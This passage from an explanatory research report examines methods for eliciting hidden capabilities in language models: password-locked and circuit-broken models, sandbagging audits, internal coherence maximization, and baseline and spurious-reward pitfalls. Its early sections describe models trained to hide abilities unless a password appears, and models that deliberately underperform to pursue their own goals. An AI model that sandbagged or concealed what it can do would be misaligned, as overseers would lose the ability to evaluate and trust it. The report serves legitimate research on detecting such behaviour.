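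The weak answers came from a much smaller model. The strong answers usually came from a version of the locked model's base model that the researchers had trained to do the task well. After training on both, the locked model performs well when the password surrounds the problem and imitates the smaller model when it doesn't. Its score without the password is the baseline, and its score with the password is the ceiling. The researchers then apply an elicitation method without the password and measure how close the model's score gets to the ceiling.

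Greenblatt and colleagues used passwords to lock models' ability to write code, solve mathematics problems, explain the mistake in a piece of code, and answer MMLU questions. They first tried fine-tuning on good demonstrations. When answers were long, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. On the code explanations, models fine-tuned on reference answers never scored as high as the locked models did with the password.

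Training on demonstrations from one subject often unlocked the model's abilities in other subjects, even when each subject had its own password. For example, demonstrations from one kind of mathematics problem worked about as well as demonstrations from all kinds. The training seems to have made the model try to answer correctly in general.

If nobody can check a task, its overseer has no good demonstrations to train on. To imitate this, the researchers used demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often answered incorrectly. The locked models did better than Llama 7B itself, much as students outperform their supervisors in weak-to-strong experiments. But they often scored far lower than they did with the password, and more demonstrations did not help.

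The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct answer without providing good demonstrations. This recovered most of the performance on code and on explaining mistakes, provided that the locked model's default answers were good enough to start from. On mathematics, the locked model imitated a smaller model so poor that training rarely found a correct solution to reward, and the results were worse. When the researchers replaced the weak answers with random tokens, reinforcement learning had no correct answers to reinforce. The method suits safety testers who can mark answers, but an overseer without a trusted evaluator couldn't supply the rewards.

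Training can also weaken a lock without supplying any good answers. To check for this, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on demonstrations from the weak model those locked models had learned to imitate. Correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks. A small gain on a locked model may therefore reflect a fragile lock more than a good elicitation method.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, compares elicitation methods on circuit-broken models, which are password-locked models that have been trained further. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains that ordinary locking trains the model's outputs to change when the password is missing, while circuit-breaking also trains its internal activity to change. This is expected to make the capability harder to recover.

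The ranking of methods in *The Elicitation Game* depended on the task. Prompting unlocked both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning got the circuit-broken ones to write good code. The ranking probably also depends on how researchers build the lock. Greenblatt and colleagues locked their MMLU models using a prompt that already contained a correctly answered question, so that the models would perform badly even after seeing a good example. They did not specifically try to make any of their models resist prompting, and they consider the models a poor test of prompting methods. They also point out that whether a method unlocks a model depends on the quality of the lock as well as the strength of the method. A study should therefore try each method on several locks of increasing difficulty.

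An elicitation method can end up relying on the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability* tests a method that compares a model's internal activity when it answers honestly with its activity when it hides what it can do. To produce the honest condition, the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reply and let the model continue, which partly restored the capability. They didn't supply the password, even though that was the obvious approach, because a tester who knows the password has no need for elicitation.

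The main objection to this design is that a planted capability may be easier to recover than a natural one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studies sandbagging, in which models deliberately perform below their ability. The paper urges caution about its own successes with training-based elicitation, because a model that underperforms to pursue its own goal may be harder to unlock than a password-locked one. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why planted capabilities could be easier to recover. A password-locked model may follow a simple rule, while the causes of a natural failure may depend on context in complicated ways. Researchers also train the strong behaviour into the model shortly before hiding it, which may make it unusually easy to recover. And the locked model's weak answers are usually at least attempts at the task, which reinforcement learning can improve on.

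An experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the method of locking matters. They trained tiny models, with 18 million parameters, to apply sequences of simple functions to a short list of numbers. Some models first learned the task openly and acquired the lock in later fine-tuning, while others learned the task and the lock together from the start. The second group could still be unlocked, but this took two to four times as many examples. The results on this toy task can't show how much harder it would be to recover a natural capability in a large model.

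Password-locking also tests only capabilities that some prompt could reveal. According to Greenblatt and colleagues, a model has a capability if it performs well on some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply the capability. Asking the model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not. This definition excludes abilities that a little fine-tuning would bring out but no prompt can, so success on a locked model is weak evidence that a method can elicit them.

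Testers can make the test harder by also withholding which models are locked. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a team had to work out which models were underperforming. Several techniques looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew the answer, so the paper does not treat this as strong evidence that the team could have won with them. One team and ten models are also too few to estimate how often a technique would succeed. A larger study could mix locked models with models that lack the capability. If a method improved both kinds equally, it would probably be teaching the task rather than unlocking an existing capability.

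### Which design suits which claim

- To support the claim that people can get reliable answers to questions beyond their own ability, use sandwiching with real people. Keep all the right answers from them until the end, and record how confident they are.
- To compare many ways of training on flawed labels, use weak-to-strong experiments, which need no human participants. Include several unlike tasks, and report the student's out-of-the-box score as well as the supervisor's.
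- To show that a method can find a capability that is certainly present, use password-locked models, then circuit-broken ones. If planted capabilities are easier to recover than natural ones, a failure here counts heavily against a method, while a success counts only moderately in its favour.
- To test a method that uses no outside labels, drop the supervisor and keep only the withheld key. The best tasks are ones that people do badly but where a record supplies the truth, such as telling which of two blog posts a man wrote.

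## Running a method that uses no outside labels: internal coherence maximization

The blog-post task comes from experiments with internal coherence maximization (ICM). In ICM, a base model labels a set of examples itself, and researchers then fine-tune it on those labels. The model's first labels may be poor, so most of the method is a search for better ones, guided by how well the labels fit together.

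An earlier method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), also relied on consistency but read the answers from a model's activations. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and trained a probe to give each statement a probability of being true. Training used no labels and only pushed the two probabilities to add up to 1, with one of them close to 0. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for zero-shot prompting corrected for bias towards one answer and 83.7% for a probe trained on golden labels. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between zero-shot prompting and the supervised probe. But any rule that picks exactly one statement from each pair meets both training conditions, even if it always picks the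 false one or uses something unrelated to truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the conditions, and showed experimentally that CCS and similar methods sometimes found the most prominent feature in the activations instead of what the model knew.

### Scoring a set of labels

ICM adds a requirement that all the labels in a dataset should fit together, and not only the two in each pair. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* calls this mutual predictability and defines it as

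P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples in D)

where xᵢ is an example, such as a proposed solution to a mathematics problem, and yᵢ is its current label. To compute one term, the program puts every other labelled example into the prompt, adds xᵢ, and reads off the probability that the model gives to yᵢ. It does this for each example in turn and adds up the logarithms. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the best possible total is 0, when the model is certain of every label. Labels that follow a concept the model recognises, such as correctness, come close to this because the other examples show the model which concept to apply. If the labels are random, the other examples help little. Each label then has a probability of about a half and lowers the total by about 0.7.

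*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) compares this quantity with the probability of the whole sequence of labels, which is the product of the model's probabilities for each label given only the labels before it. When there are many examples that depend only weakly on one another, a prompt soon contains nearly all the information it can offer about the next label. Adding the later labels then changes little, so the two quantities approximately agree, and ICM looks for roughly the set of labels to which the model assigns the highest joint probability.

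Unfortunately, the most probable set may be one in which every label is the same. If a prompt shows a hundred claims all marked "True", the model will predict "True" for the next claim, almost regardless of its content. The labels are then highly predictable but contain no information.

To prevent this, the researchers add a rule about which labels contradict each other. In mathematics, two solutions to the same problem can't both be true if their final answers differ. In comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. The full score is

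U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where I(D) counts the contradictions and α sets the weight of predictability. The published formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order, so a contradiction costs 2 points.

With α at its usual starting value of 50, this penalty is small. In a made-up example, 100 claims form 50 mirrored comparisons. If all the labels are "True" and the model gives each a probability of 0.99, P(D) is about −1 and the contradictions subtract 100 points, so U is about −150. If the labels are all correct and the model gives each a probability of 0.90, there are no contradictions, but U is about −527, so the useless labels score higher. The researchers found that maximising U left many contradictions in practice, so the search also repairs contradictions directly.

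If every correct label is reversed, the labels still form a regular pattern. CCS cannot distinguish the correct set from the reversed one, but ICM often can because its labels are words with meanings. In one of the paper's examples, the claims compare honesty with lying and correct code with code that hacks its tests. Labeling honesty and correct code "more harmless" fits the meaning the model has learned for that word, so these labels score higher than the reversed ones.

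### Searching for better labels

Trying every possible set of labels is out of the question, since even 100 two-way labels allow about 10³⁰ combinations. ICM instead builds up the set step by step:

1. **Start.** The program picks a few examples, typically eight, and labels them at random.
2. **Choose an example.** This can be an unlabelled example or one that already has a label, so the search can revisit its mistakes. Unlabelled examples with a logical connection to labelled ones get a much higher chance of selection, for instance 100 times higher.
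3. **Label it.** The model sees all the other labelled examples and supplies the label it finds most probable.
4. **Repair contradictions.** If two labels contradict each other, the program tries every consistent combination for that pair and adopts the one with the highest U, provided it beats the current score.
5. **Accept or reject.** The program keeps the changes if they raise U. If they change U by a negative amount Δ, it keeps them with probability exp(Δ/T), then returns to step 2.

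The temperature, T, starts at 10 and falls during the search, which makes the search less likely to accept changes for the worse. Accepting some of these changes helps it escape from a set of labels that no single change would improve. This technique is called simulated annealing.

The paper illustrates the search with the claims 5 + 5 = 8, 3 + 4 = 7 and 5 + 5 = 10. Suppose that the first two have received the random label "True" and that U is −71.4. The program then chooses 5 + 5 = 10, and the model labels it "True" as well. The first and third claims now contradict each other, so the program compares the alternatives. With invented probabilities and α = 50, the scores might be:

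| 5 + 5 = 8 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Probability of each label, given the other two | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | 0.20, 0.95, 0.90 | −90.3 |
| True | True | False | 0.30, 0.40, 0.10 | −221.1 |
| False | True | False | 0.70, 0.50, 0.10 | −167.6 |
| False | True | True | 0.80, 0.90, 0.90 | −21.7 |

The last row scores highest, and since −21.7 is above −71.4, the program keeps it. Adding the new claim has led the program to correct a label that was wrong from the start. Without the repair step, the program would have compared −90.3 with −71.4 and probably rejected the new, correct label.

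Next, the program chooses a fourth claim, 9 + 2 = 12, and the model labels it "False" with a probability of 0.90. If this leaves the other three probabilities unchanged, U falls by 5.3, because every additional label adds a negative term. The program would still have about a 41% chance of keeping the label at this early stage, but only about a 2% chance at the thousandth step. A label that makes the others easier to predict can raise U and be kept at any stage.

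The number of random labels at the start matters. With none, the model did little better than chance because nothing in the prompt showed it what the task was. When every example started with a random or zero-shot label, the search often got stuck. Starting with a few labels that were all wrong lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately, presumably because the search later corrected many of them.

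The researchers set α without using labels, starting at 50 and sometimes lowering it to 20 or 30 if the search was rejecting too many examples. But they preferred eight starting labels because of preliminary experiments, which presumably involved checking accuracy.

ICM also takes a lot of compute. The ICM paper reports an average of only 2.0 to 3.9 steps per example when labelling 128 examples, but Shrivastava and colleagues point out that computing U takes a separate run of the model for every example labelled so far, so the total compute grows with the square of the dataset's size. They needed hours to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model on four H200 chips.

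### Results on tasks with answer keys

The main experiments turned three datasets into true-or-false tasks, with between 2,048 and 2,560 training examples each:

- For GSM8K, the model judged whether solutions written by language models were correct. A golden label took the working into account as well as the final answer, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the working against the dataset's own solution.
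- For TruthfulQA, the model judged whether each proposed answer to a question was correct.
- For Alpaca, it judged which of two assistant responses was more helpful and harmless. The test labels were majority votes of four people, while the human training labels came from one person per example.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other two. The fourth task, author gender, used the blog posts. The table shows test accuracy in per cent after training on labels from different sources, and the accuracy of CCS probes.

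| Task | ICM labels | Golden or human labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 (golden) | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 (golden) | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author gender | 79.7 | 80.5 (golden) | 77.0 | not reported |

The paper reports zero-shot scores of about 48% on GSM8K and 60% on TruthfulQA. Measured from these baselines, ICM recovered about 96% of the gap on GSM8K and 97% on TruthfulQA. Shrivastava and colleagues later came close to ICM's results on several of these tasks with simpler methods. They also suspect that label leakage inflated the TruthfulQA score, and they could not reproduce the search's results on Alpaca and author gender.

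The Alpaca result is harder to interpret because it compares ICM with training on labels from single annotators. ICM predicted the majority's preferences better than training on those noisier labels did. This is useful to anyone who would otherwise pay for one annotator's label per example, but it doesn't show how close ICM came to a true ceiling.

CCS scored 10 to 28 points lower, even though the researchers used the answers to pick its best layer and the better of its two orientations. Fine-tuning may explain some of the difference, because it can change the whole model, while a probe can only read existing activations.

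For author gender, five freelance annotators, all native speakers with extensive experience of reading and writing, provided the human comparison. Their accuracy of about 60% comes from only 100 test pairs, but ICM's lead of 20 points is about twice the margin of error. The annotators also labelled 48 training pairs with 53.8% accuracy, and prompting the model with these labels failed to bring out its full ability. Human supervision therefore limited the model's performance on this task, while ICM did not. However, as noted earlier, Shrivastava and colleagues found only a small gap for any method to close on this task, which makes the example weaker.

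To test whether any set of mostly correct labels would help a base model as much as ICM's, the researchers made a second set with the same accuracy but with the mistakes placed at random. Prompts containing ICM's labels always gave substantially better results. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* reports the same pattern on four datasets about people's opinions and preferences. The advantage was about eight points on two opinion surveys, and on one of these the equally accurate but less coherent labels did no better than a zero-shot prompt.

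The likely reason is that random mistakes obscure which concept the labels express, while ICM's mistakes tend to follow the model's understanding of that concept. This helps when the understanding is good, but if the model has a consistent misconception, training on coherent labels could make it apply the misconception more reliably.

The researchers also removed the rule against contradictions. On TruthfulQA, this made the results only moderately worse. On Alpaca, the search almost always gave every example the same label. They concluded that mutual predictability is responsible for most of ICM's success and that the rule mainly prevents this collapse. However, the simpler methods succeed without directly optimising mutual predictability, which casts some doubt on its importance to ICM's success.

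### Training an assistant

Each example in a chat assistant's training data can contain thousands of tokens, so the labelled examples can't all fit in a single prompt. The paper's revised version, from January 2026, describes a variant for such data. The model first labels every example zero-shot. The program then divides the data into several parts, fine-tunes a copy of the model on all but one part, and uses that copy to relabel the part left out. It does this for each part and repeats the cycle several times. Examples that could contradict each other stay in the same part, and the program resolves contradictions in favour of the label the model is most confident about.

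This variant keeps the idea that each label should be predictable from the others, but it never computes U and has no step for rejecting a change. It also begins by labelling everything zero-shot, a starting point that often trapped the original search. So the results on the four tasks above are only indirect evidence that the variant works.

The researchers used ICM to train reward models, which score an assistant's responses, and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark with its own answer key. A reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 0.74 after training on 512 pairs of responses labelled by ICM and 0.79 after training on 5,000, which was 6% better than training on 512 human labels. Training on 5,000 human labels gave a higher average still. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, covering chat and mathematics, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained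 on 5,000 human labels scored 0.66. Those labels may have taught the model something new or elicited an ability that ICM did not.

Reinforcement learning with an ICM-trained reward model then produced the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant mentioned earlier. This assistant and its human-supervised counterpart each trained for 250,000 episodes. The researchers suspect the ICM-based assistant did worse on mathematics and coding because the production-grade human labels were especially good in those areas, where answers are clearly right or wrong. They also report that training with the unsupervised reward model was faster, for example 2.5 times as fast on chat.

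The evaluation of the assistants used only the prompts from RewardBench, and another reward model scored the responses. The assistants' tie on average is therefore a weaker result than the GSM8K accuracies or the reward models' scores, both of which are based on answer keys.

The first version of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, from June 2025, reported a different experiment with a more favourable result. The ICM assistant, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained for 20,000 episodes, won 60% of comparisons with a human-supervised assistant, as judged by the reward model for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the human-supervised assistant was weak. Anthropic's released version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training, beat the human-supervised assistant 92% of the time. The claim that ICM outperformed human supervision in training an assistant comes from this experiment, and the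 revised one supports only rough equality.

### A preference the model could not know

ICM did no better than chance on the task with poems about the sun, which the researchers designed to be impossible for it. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems and kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun. The golden label always favoured that poem, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was told only to judge which poem was better.

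This is a useful negative control, because the score would probably have been well above chance if a fault in the shared code had leaked the golden labels to the method. The test can't detect a leak specific to another dataset, such as the one suspected in TruthfulQA.

The poem task also shows a limit of the gap-recovered formula. A model trained on golden labels could presumably learn to look for the word "sun" and score close to 100%, so ICM would have recovered none of a very large gap. But this wouldn't measure how well ICM elicits what a model already knows, because the golden labels would have taught the model the preference.

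The model presumably has its own ideas about what makes a poem good, and ICM may well have found a coherent set of labels based on them. U would not have revealed that these labels reflected a different taste from the intended one. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues accept that people still need to supply a task description or a set of principles, since the method gives them only limited control over the resulting model. A description that mentioned the sun would probably have made the poem task easy.

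The researchers describe the preference as not "salient" to the model, but their poem test covers only the extreme case in which the model has no information about it. Farquhar and colleagues' objection to CCS concerns a harder case, in which the model has the right concept but another one is more salient. A coherent set of labels could then reflect the wrong concept, and the poem test doesn't measure how often that would happen.

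## Setting the out-of-the-box baseline

ICM's results look most impressive next to the zero-shot scores. On GSM8K, the base model's accuracy at judging solutions rose from about 48% zero-shot to 77% with ICM. Each solution is judged either true or false, so 48% is about what guessing would give. A model can score at chance because it can't tell good solutions from bad ones, or because the prompt hasn't made clear what kind of reply to give. In the second case, almost anything that clarifies the task will raise the score, and an elaborate method may be credited with a gain that a better prompt would also have produced.

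Experimenters can guard against this by running cheaper alternatives first:

| Comparison | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| 1. Zero-shot prompt | The model does the task anyway when asked |
| 2. Tuned prompt, with better wording, format and settings | The first prompt was faulty |
| 3. Post-trained chat model | Ordinary assistant training already brings the ability out |
| 4. Few-shot prompt with random labels | The method only shows the model what the task looks like |
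| 5. Simple bootstrapping, where the model's answers become examples in its next prompt | The rest of the method's machinery adds nothing |
| 6. Golden-label ceiling | There was little room for a gain in the first place |

The baseline in the gap-recovered formula should be the better of the two zero-shot scores, plain or tuned. Random-label prompts and bootstrapping also need no outside labels, so anyone who could run a new unsupervised method could run them instead. A new method that only ties with them may still work, but it does not justify the extra effort.

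### How a prompt can depress the baseline

According to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the ICM researchers' zero-shot prompt was a highly optimised one that Anthropic had used to make base models behave like assistants. But Shrivastava and colleagues found that the prompt format in the ICM code ended with a stray space, which may have lowered the scores.

The trailing space matters because a Llama token for a word usually includes the space before it. The natural continuation of "The capital of France is" is therefore a single token containing a space and "Paris". If the prompt already ends with a space, that token would produce two spaces in a row, which is rare in the training text. Number tokens don't include the space, and in the researchers' example the model continued with a distance from Spain in kilometres. On the actual tasks, the most probable continuations were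 mostly numbers, although the prompt called for "True" or "False".

A program can compute an accuracy by checking which of the two permitted words has the higher probability, even if both probabilities are tiny. The fault therefore lowers the score without causing an error. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy a little and random-label few-shot accuracy more, so adding a constant to all the published figures would not correct them. An experimenter can detect this kind of fault without golden labels by measuring how much of the probability falls on the permitted answers.

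Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list other settings that can lower a baseline score. The program that extracts answers may miss a correct one in an unexpected format, or a token limit may cut off a solution before it reaches the answer. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, may differ from the recommended value. They recommend few-shot prompts, which help a model follow the required format.

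Tuning a prompt by its accuracy requires golden labels, which a real user of an unsupervised method would not have. This is acceptable for a baseline because it makes the test stricter. But the experimenter should choose the prompt on separate questions, since the best of fifty prompts on the test questions will have scored highest partly by luck.

### The author-gender example

When Shrivastava and colleagues re-ran the author-gender task, the zero-shot score rose from about 65% to 75% and the ceiling fell from about 80% to 78%. This reduced the largest possible gain from about 15 points to 3.

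Suppose a method only undid the effect of a poor prompt, raising accuracy from 65% to 75%. It would have recovered two thirds of the gap between the published baseline and ceiling, but none of the gap between the new ones. Mixing the two sets of figures doesn't work either. With ICM's published score of about 80% and the new baseline and ceiling, ICM would have recovered about 1.7 times the gap, which is meaningless. The baseline, the method and the ceiling all have to be measured in the same set-up.

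Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't complete such a comparison for ICM. When they ran the official code on this task, label accuracy reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%, well below the accuracy of their own zero-shot prompt. The trailing space probably doesn't explain the whole ten-point difference between the two baselines, since removing it changed zero-shot scores only slightly.

The model still outperforms people on this task, because the human annotators scored about 60%. But if the new baseline is right, a simple question was enough to get most of the model's performance, so little of the ability was latent and the task is a poor test of elicitation.

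### Chat models as a comparison

A chat model shows what ordinary post-training can elicit. *Unsupervised Elicitation* reports that ICM beat zero-shot commercial chat models by a large margin on the paper's three main tasks. A base model's unfamiliarity with instructions can't explain that result, because chat models have been trained extensively to follow them.

Losing to a chat model is harder to interpret, because its developers may have taught it something new or may have elicited what the base model already had. Llama 2's chat models, for example, were trained on nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million human preference judgements. A chat model's performance can therefore suggest that an elicitation method has missed something, but it isn't an upper bound on the base model's latent capability.

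### Random labels and simple bootstrapping

Shrivastava and colleagues re-examined ICM in 2026 by testing simpler methods on the same datasets. For a random-label prompt, they picked examples from the training set and labelled half of them "True" and half "False", regardless of content. For bootstrapping, they used three steps:

1. The model labels some examples zero-shot.
2. Eight of these examples, with the model's own labels, go into a prompt that the model uses to label a new batch.
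3. Labels from that batch go into a longer prompt, with 128 examples, for the test questions.

The best simple method also removed contradictions between rounds. For each GSM8K problem, the program found the solution that the model rated most likely to be true. If the model rated it more likely true than false, the program marked that solution and any others with the same final answer "True", and the rest "False".

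The researchers also fine-tuned models on labels from each method. They labelled 512 examples, trained the model on them, used the updated model to label the next 512, and continued this way through three passes over the training set. The table shows how much of the gap each method recovered, as a range across GSM8K, Alpaca and TruthfulQA. The gap is between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many golden labels in the first column, and between the model before fine-tuning and one fine-tuned on golden labels in the second.

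| Method | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random-label few-shot | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Random labels help because the examples still show the model what the inputs look like, that it has to judge a claim rather than continue a conversation, and that the answer is one of two words. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought accuracy to within a point of the accuracy of few-shot prompting with golden labels.

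On GSM8K, accuracy using random labels levelled off at about 61% with four examples, while golden labels raised it to about 68% with sixteen. Two rounds of bootstrapping closed much of this gap. The model's own labels were right often enough to show which solutions counted as true, and the better examples then made its labels more accurate.

The author-gender task is an exception. Random-label prompts did significantly worse there than zero-shot prompts, perhaps because the model could already interpret the question and the wrong labels were misleading. One round of bootstrapping was enough to match golden few-shot prompting on this task. Random labels don't always give a stronger baseline than a zero-shot prompt, so an experimenter should run both comparisons.

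Even fine-tuning on zero-shot labels with the contradictions removed almost matched fine-tuning on golden labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, though not for TruthfulQA. Once there were several rounds, choosing only the model's most confident labels for the next prompt added little over ordinary bootstrapping. More rounds or longer prompts improved few-shot accuracy by at most a point or two.

The simple methods are also much faster. Labeling 1,000 examples took about 40 minutes when bootstrapping up to 128 examples and a few minutes with shorter prompts, whereas ICM took hours to label 256.

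Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that closing most of the gap on datasets like these is not a very high bar. This weakens the case for ICM's elaborate search more than the case for unsupervised elicitation, since bootstrapping, which is also unsupervised, worked well. But the tests were easy in ways that a real task might not be. The two labels were about equally common, every example had an objective answer, and no common feature of the examples was more salient to the model than the truth. On TruthfulQA, the rule for removing contradictions also relied on the golden labels, so the results there are probably too high. The figures apply to training sets of about 2,000 examples, as in the original study.

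### Random rewards in training

Reinforcement learning needs a similar comparison. Developers often train models on mathematics with verifiable rewards, where a program rewards each attempt whose final answer matches the answer key. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct rewards with worse and worse ones. Their main model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

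| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500, points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned mathematics from them. The effect also depended on the model family. Rewarding wrong answers clearly improved the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models too, but Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse with random or wrong-answer rewards. The OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards.

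Part of the explanation is that the Qwen model already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers before this training, although it couldn't run the code. It was right in 61% of those answers and 28% of the others. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in more than 90% of its answers. The training mostly made the model use its better approach more often.

A prompt can do much the same. When Shao and colleagues forced each reply to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the untrained model's score rose to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, because that model had no useful tendency to reason in code. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the Qwen model's score by 19.4 points.

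The chat template matters even more. It consists of the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's, and a base model may never have learned to use it. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured 50.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the template and 72.2% without it. The next table subtracts each of these baselines from the trained models' scores in *Spurious Rewards*.

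| Untrained model's prompt | Baseline, % | Gain from random rewards, points | Gain from correct rewards, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 49.4 | 21.4 | 29.1 |
| Forced to start with Python | 64.4 | 6.4 | 14.1 |
| Placeholder text | 68.8 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| No chat template | 72.2 | −1.4 | 6.3 |

When the baseline uses the best prompt, the gain from random rewards disappears and less than a quarter of the gain from correct rewards remains. This calculation is rough because the last baseline comes from a different laboratory. But Wu and colleagues also repeated the training and found that the apparent gains mostly brought the model up to the score it could already reach without the template. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the post-trained version of the model, scored 82–84% with or without the template, higher than any of the trained models in the table.

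Chandak and colleagues compared the baselines reported in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with scores from the model's developers or from standardised evaluations. Most of the papers had significantly under-reported the untrained model's score. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the properly measured untrained model.

A higher baseline from another source doesn't prove that training did nothing, because the better set-up might also raise the trained model's score. To find out, researchers have to test the original and trained models with the same improved prompt and settings. Chandak and colleagues therefore ask researchers to release their trained models and the individual outputs behind their scores.

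### Competing explanations for the random-reward gains

Prompt format may not be the full explanation. Wu and colleagues argue that the Qwen models had memorised the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, the Qwen model completed none of the problems this way. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards led to steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that training with spurious rewards activates stored answers. The model could recall answers and did not do so by default, but recall isn't the mathematical ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

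Shao and colleagues instead point to the training algorithm. It compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same question, so the effects of random rewards should cancel out. But the algorithm also has a clipping rule, which stops rewarding further change once a token's probability has moved by more than 20%. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024, but one with a probability of 0.85 can never reach it, because the limit would be 1.02. The researchers argue that this asymmetry strengthens the model's existing tendencies. When they turned clipping off, random rewards gave no meaningful improvement on average, although a few runs did well by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a toy problem with two equally good actions, where the algorithm came to favour whichever action started out more likely.

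Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping makes a model's outputs more predictable, but find that this alone doesn't improve accuracy. They suggest that random rewards harm a stronger model less because it makes fewer wrong attempts that could be rewarded. This explanation would also apply to uncontaminated benchmarks.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Probe with Participation Trophies* using two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after the developers had begun training on more carefully chosen data. Both versions were trained on the same attempts at synthetic arithmetic problems, with the same random rewards. When the earlier version wrote the attempts, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version wrote them, the earlier version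 gained 2.9 points and the later version gained 13.7. The number of wrong attempts rewarded by chance can't explain the differences between the versions, because it was the same for both.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and the answer format, the best of 32 training runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction and format, accuracy never exceeded 23%. This resembles the effect of random labels in a prompt, since the instruction identifies the kind of task but doesn't help the model find any answer. But the best run exaggerates the usual effect. In the experiment with shared attempts, one run went from 13.5% to 80%, while the average gain in its group was 4.5 points.

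*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews this debate and leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Whatever the cause, a run with random rewards shows how much of a gain could have occurred without the information in the real rewards. If the random-reward run does nearly as well, the experimenter can't attribute the gain to the method's particular reward signal. Shao and colleagues tested two published training methods on model families other than Qwen and found that the gains often vanished.

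### A checklist for a claimed gain

- Compare the zero-shot score with chance. If it is close to chance but golden labels raise it far above, suspect the prompt.
- Check how much probability the model gives to the permitted answers, and whether the token limit or the answer parser discards correct ones.
- Look up the untrained model's score in its developers' report and in independent evaluations. A large discrepancy needs an explanation.
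- Make sure that the baseline, the method and the ceiling share the same test questions, prompt format and settings.
- Compare the method with random-label prompts and bootstrapping as well as with a zero-shot prompt.
- If the method trains the model with rewards, look for a run with random rewards, and compare averages over several runs instead of the best ones.
- Look for the gain in more than one model family, and on questions written after the models' training data was collected.
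- Compare the gap between baseline and ceiling with the measurement error. If the gap is only about 3 points, report the scores themselves and don't rely on the share recovered.

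## Keeping the held-back answers out of the method

Even against a fair baseline, a method's score is unreliable if the golden labels have influenced the method, for example because a researcher kept changing the prompt until accuracy rose. Nobody could do that on a task without labels, so the method would probably do worse there.

### A procedure for separating the data

An elicitation experiment needs three sets of data:

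- Training inputs are the examples that the method works on, without their labels.
- Development labels are golden labels that the researchers use to compare prompts, settings and stopping points.
- Final test labels are golden labels that nobody uses until the researchers have made every choice.

Development labels are outside supervision even if the model never trains on them. They have to come from other tasks if a researcher wants to claim that a method needs no outside labels for the task being tested. For example, a researcher could develop a stopping rule on mathematics problems and apply it unchanged to comparisons of chatbot replies. If the researcher instead develops the method with 200 labels from the same task, it is a 200-label method and should be compared with the same model given those labels in its prompt or training set.

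The experiment can then go as follows:

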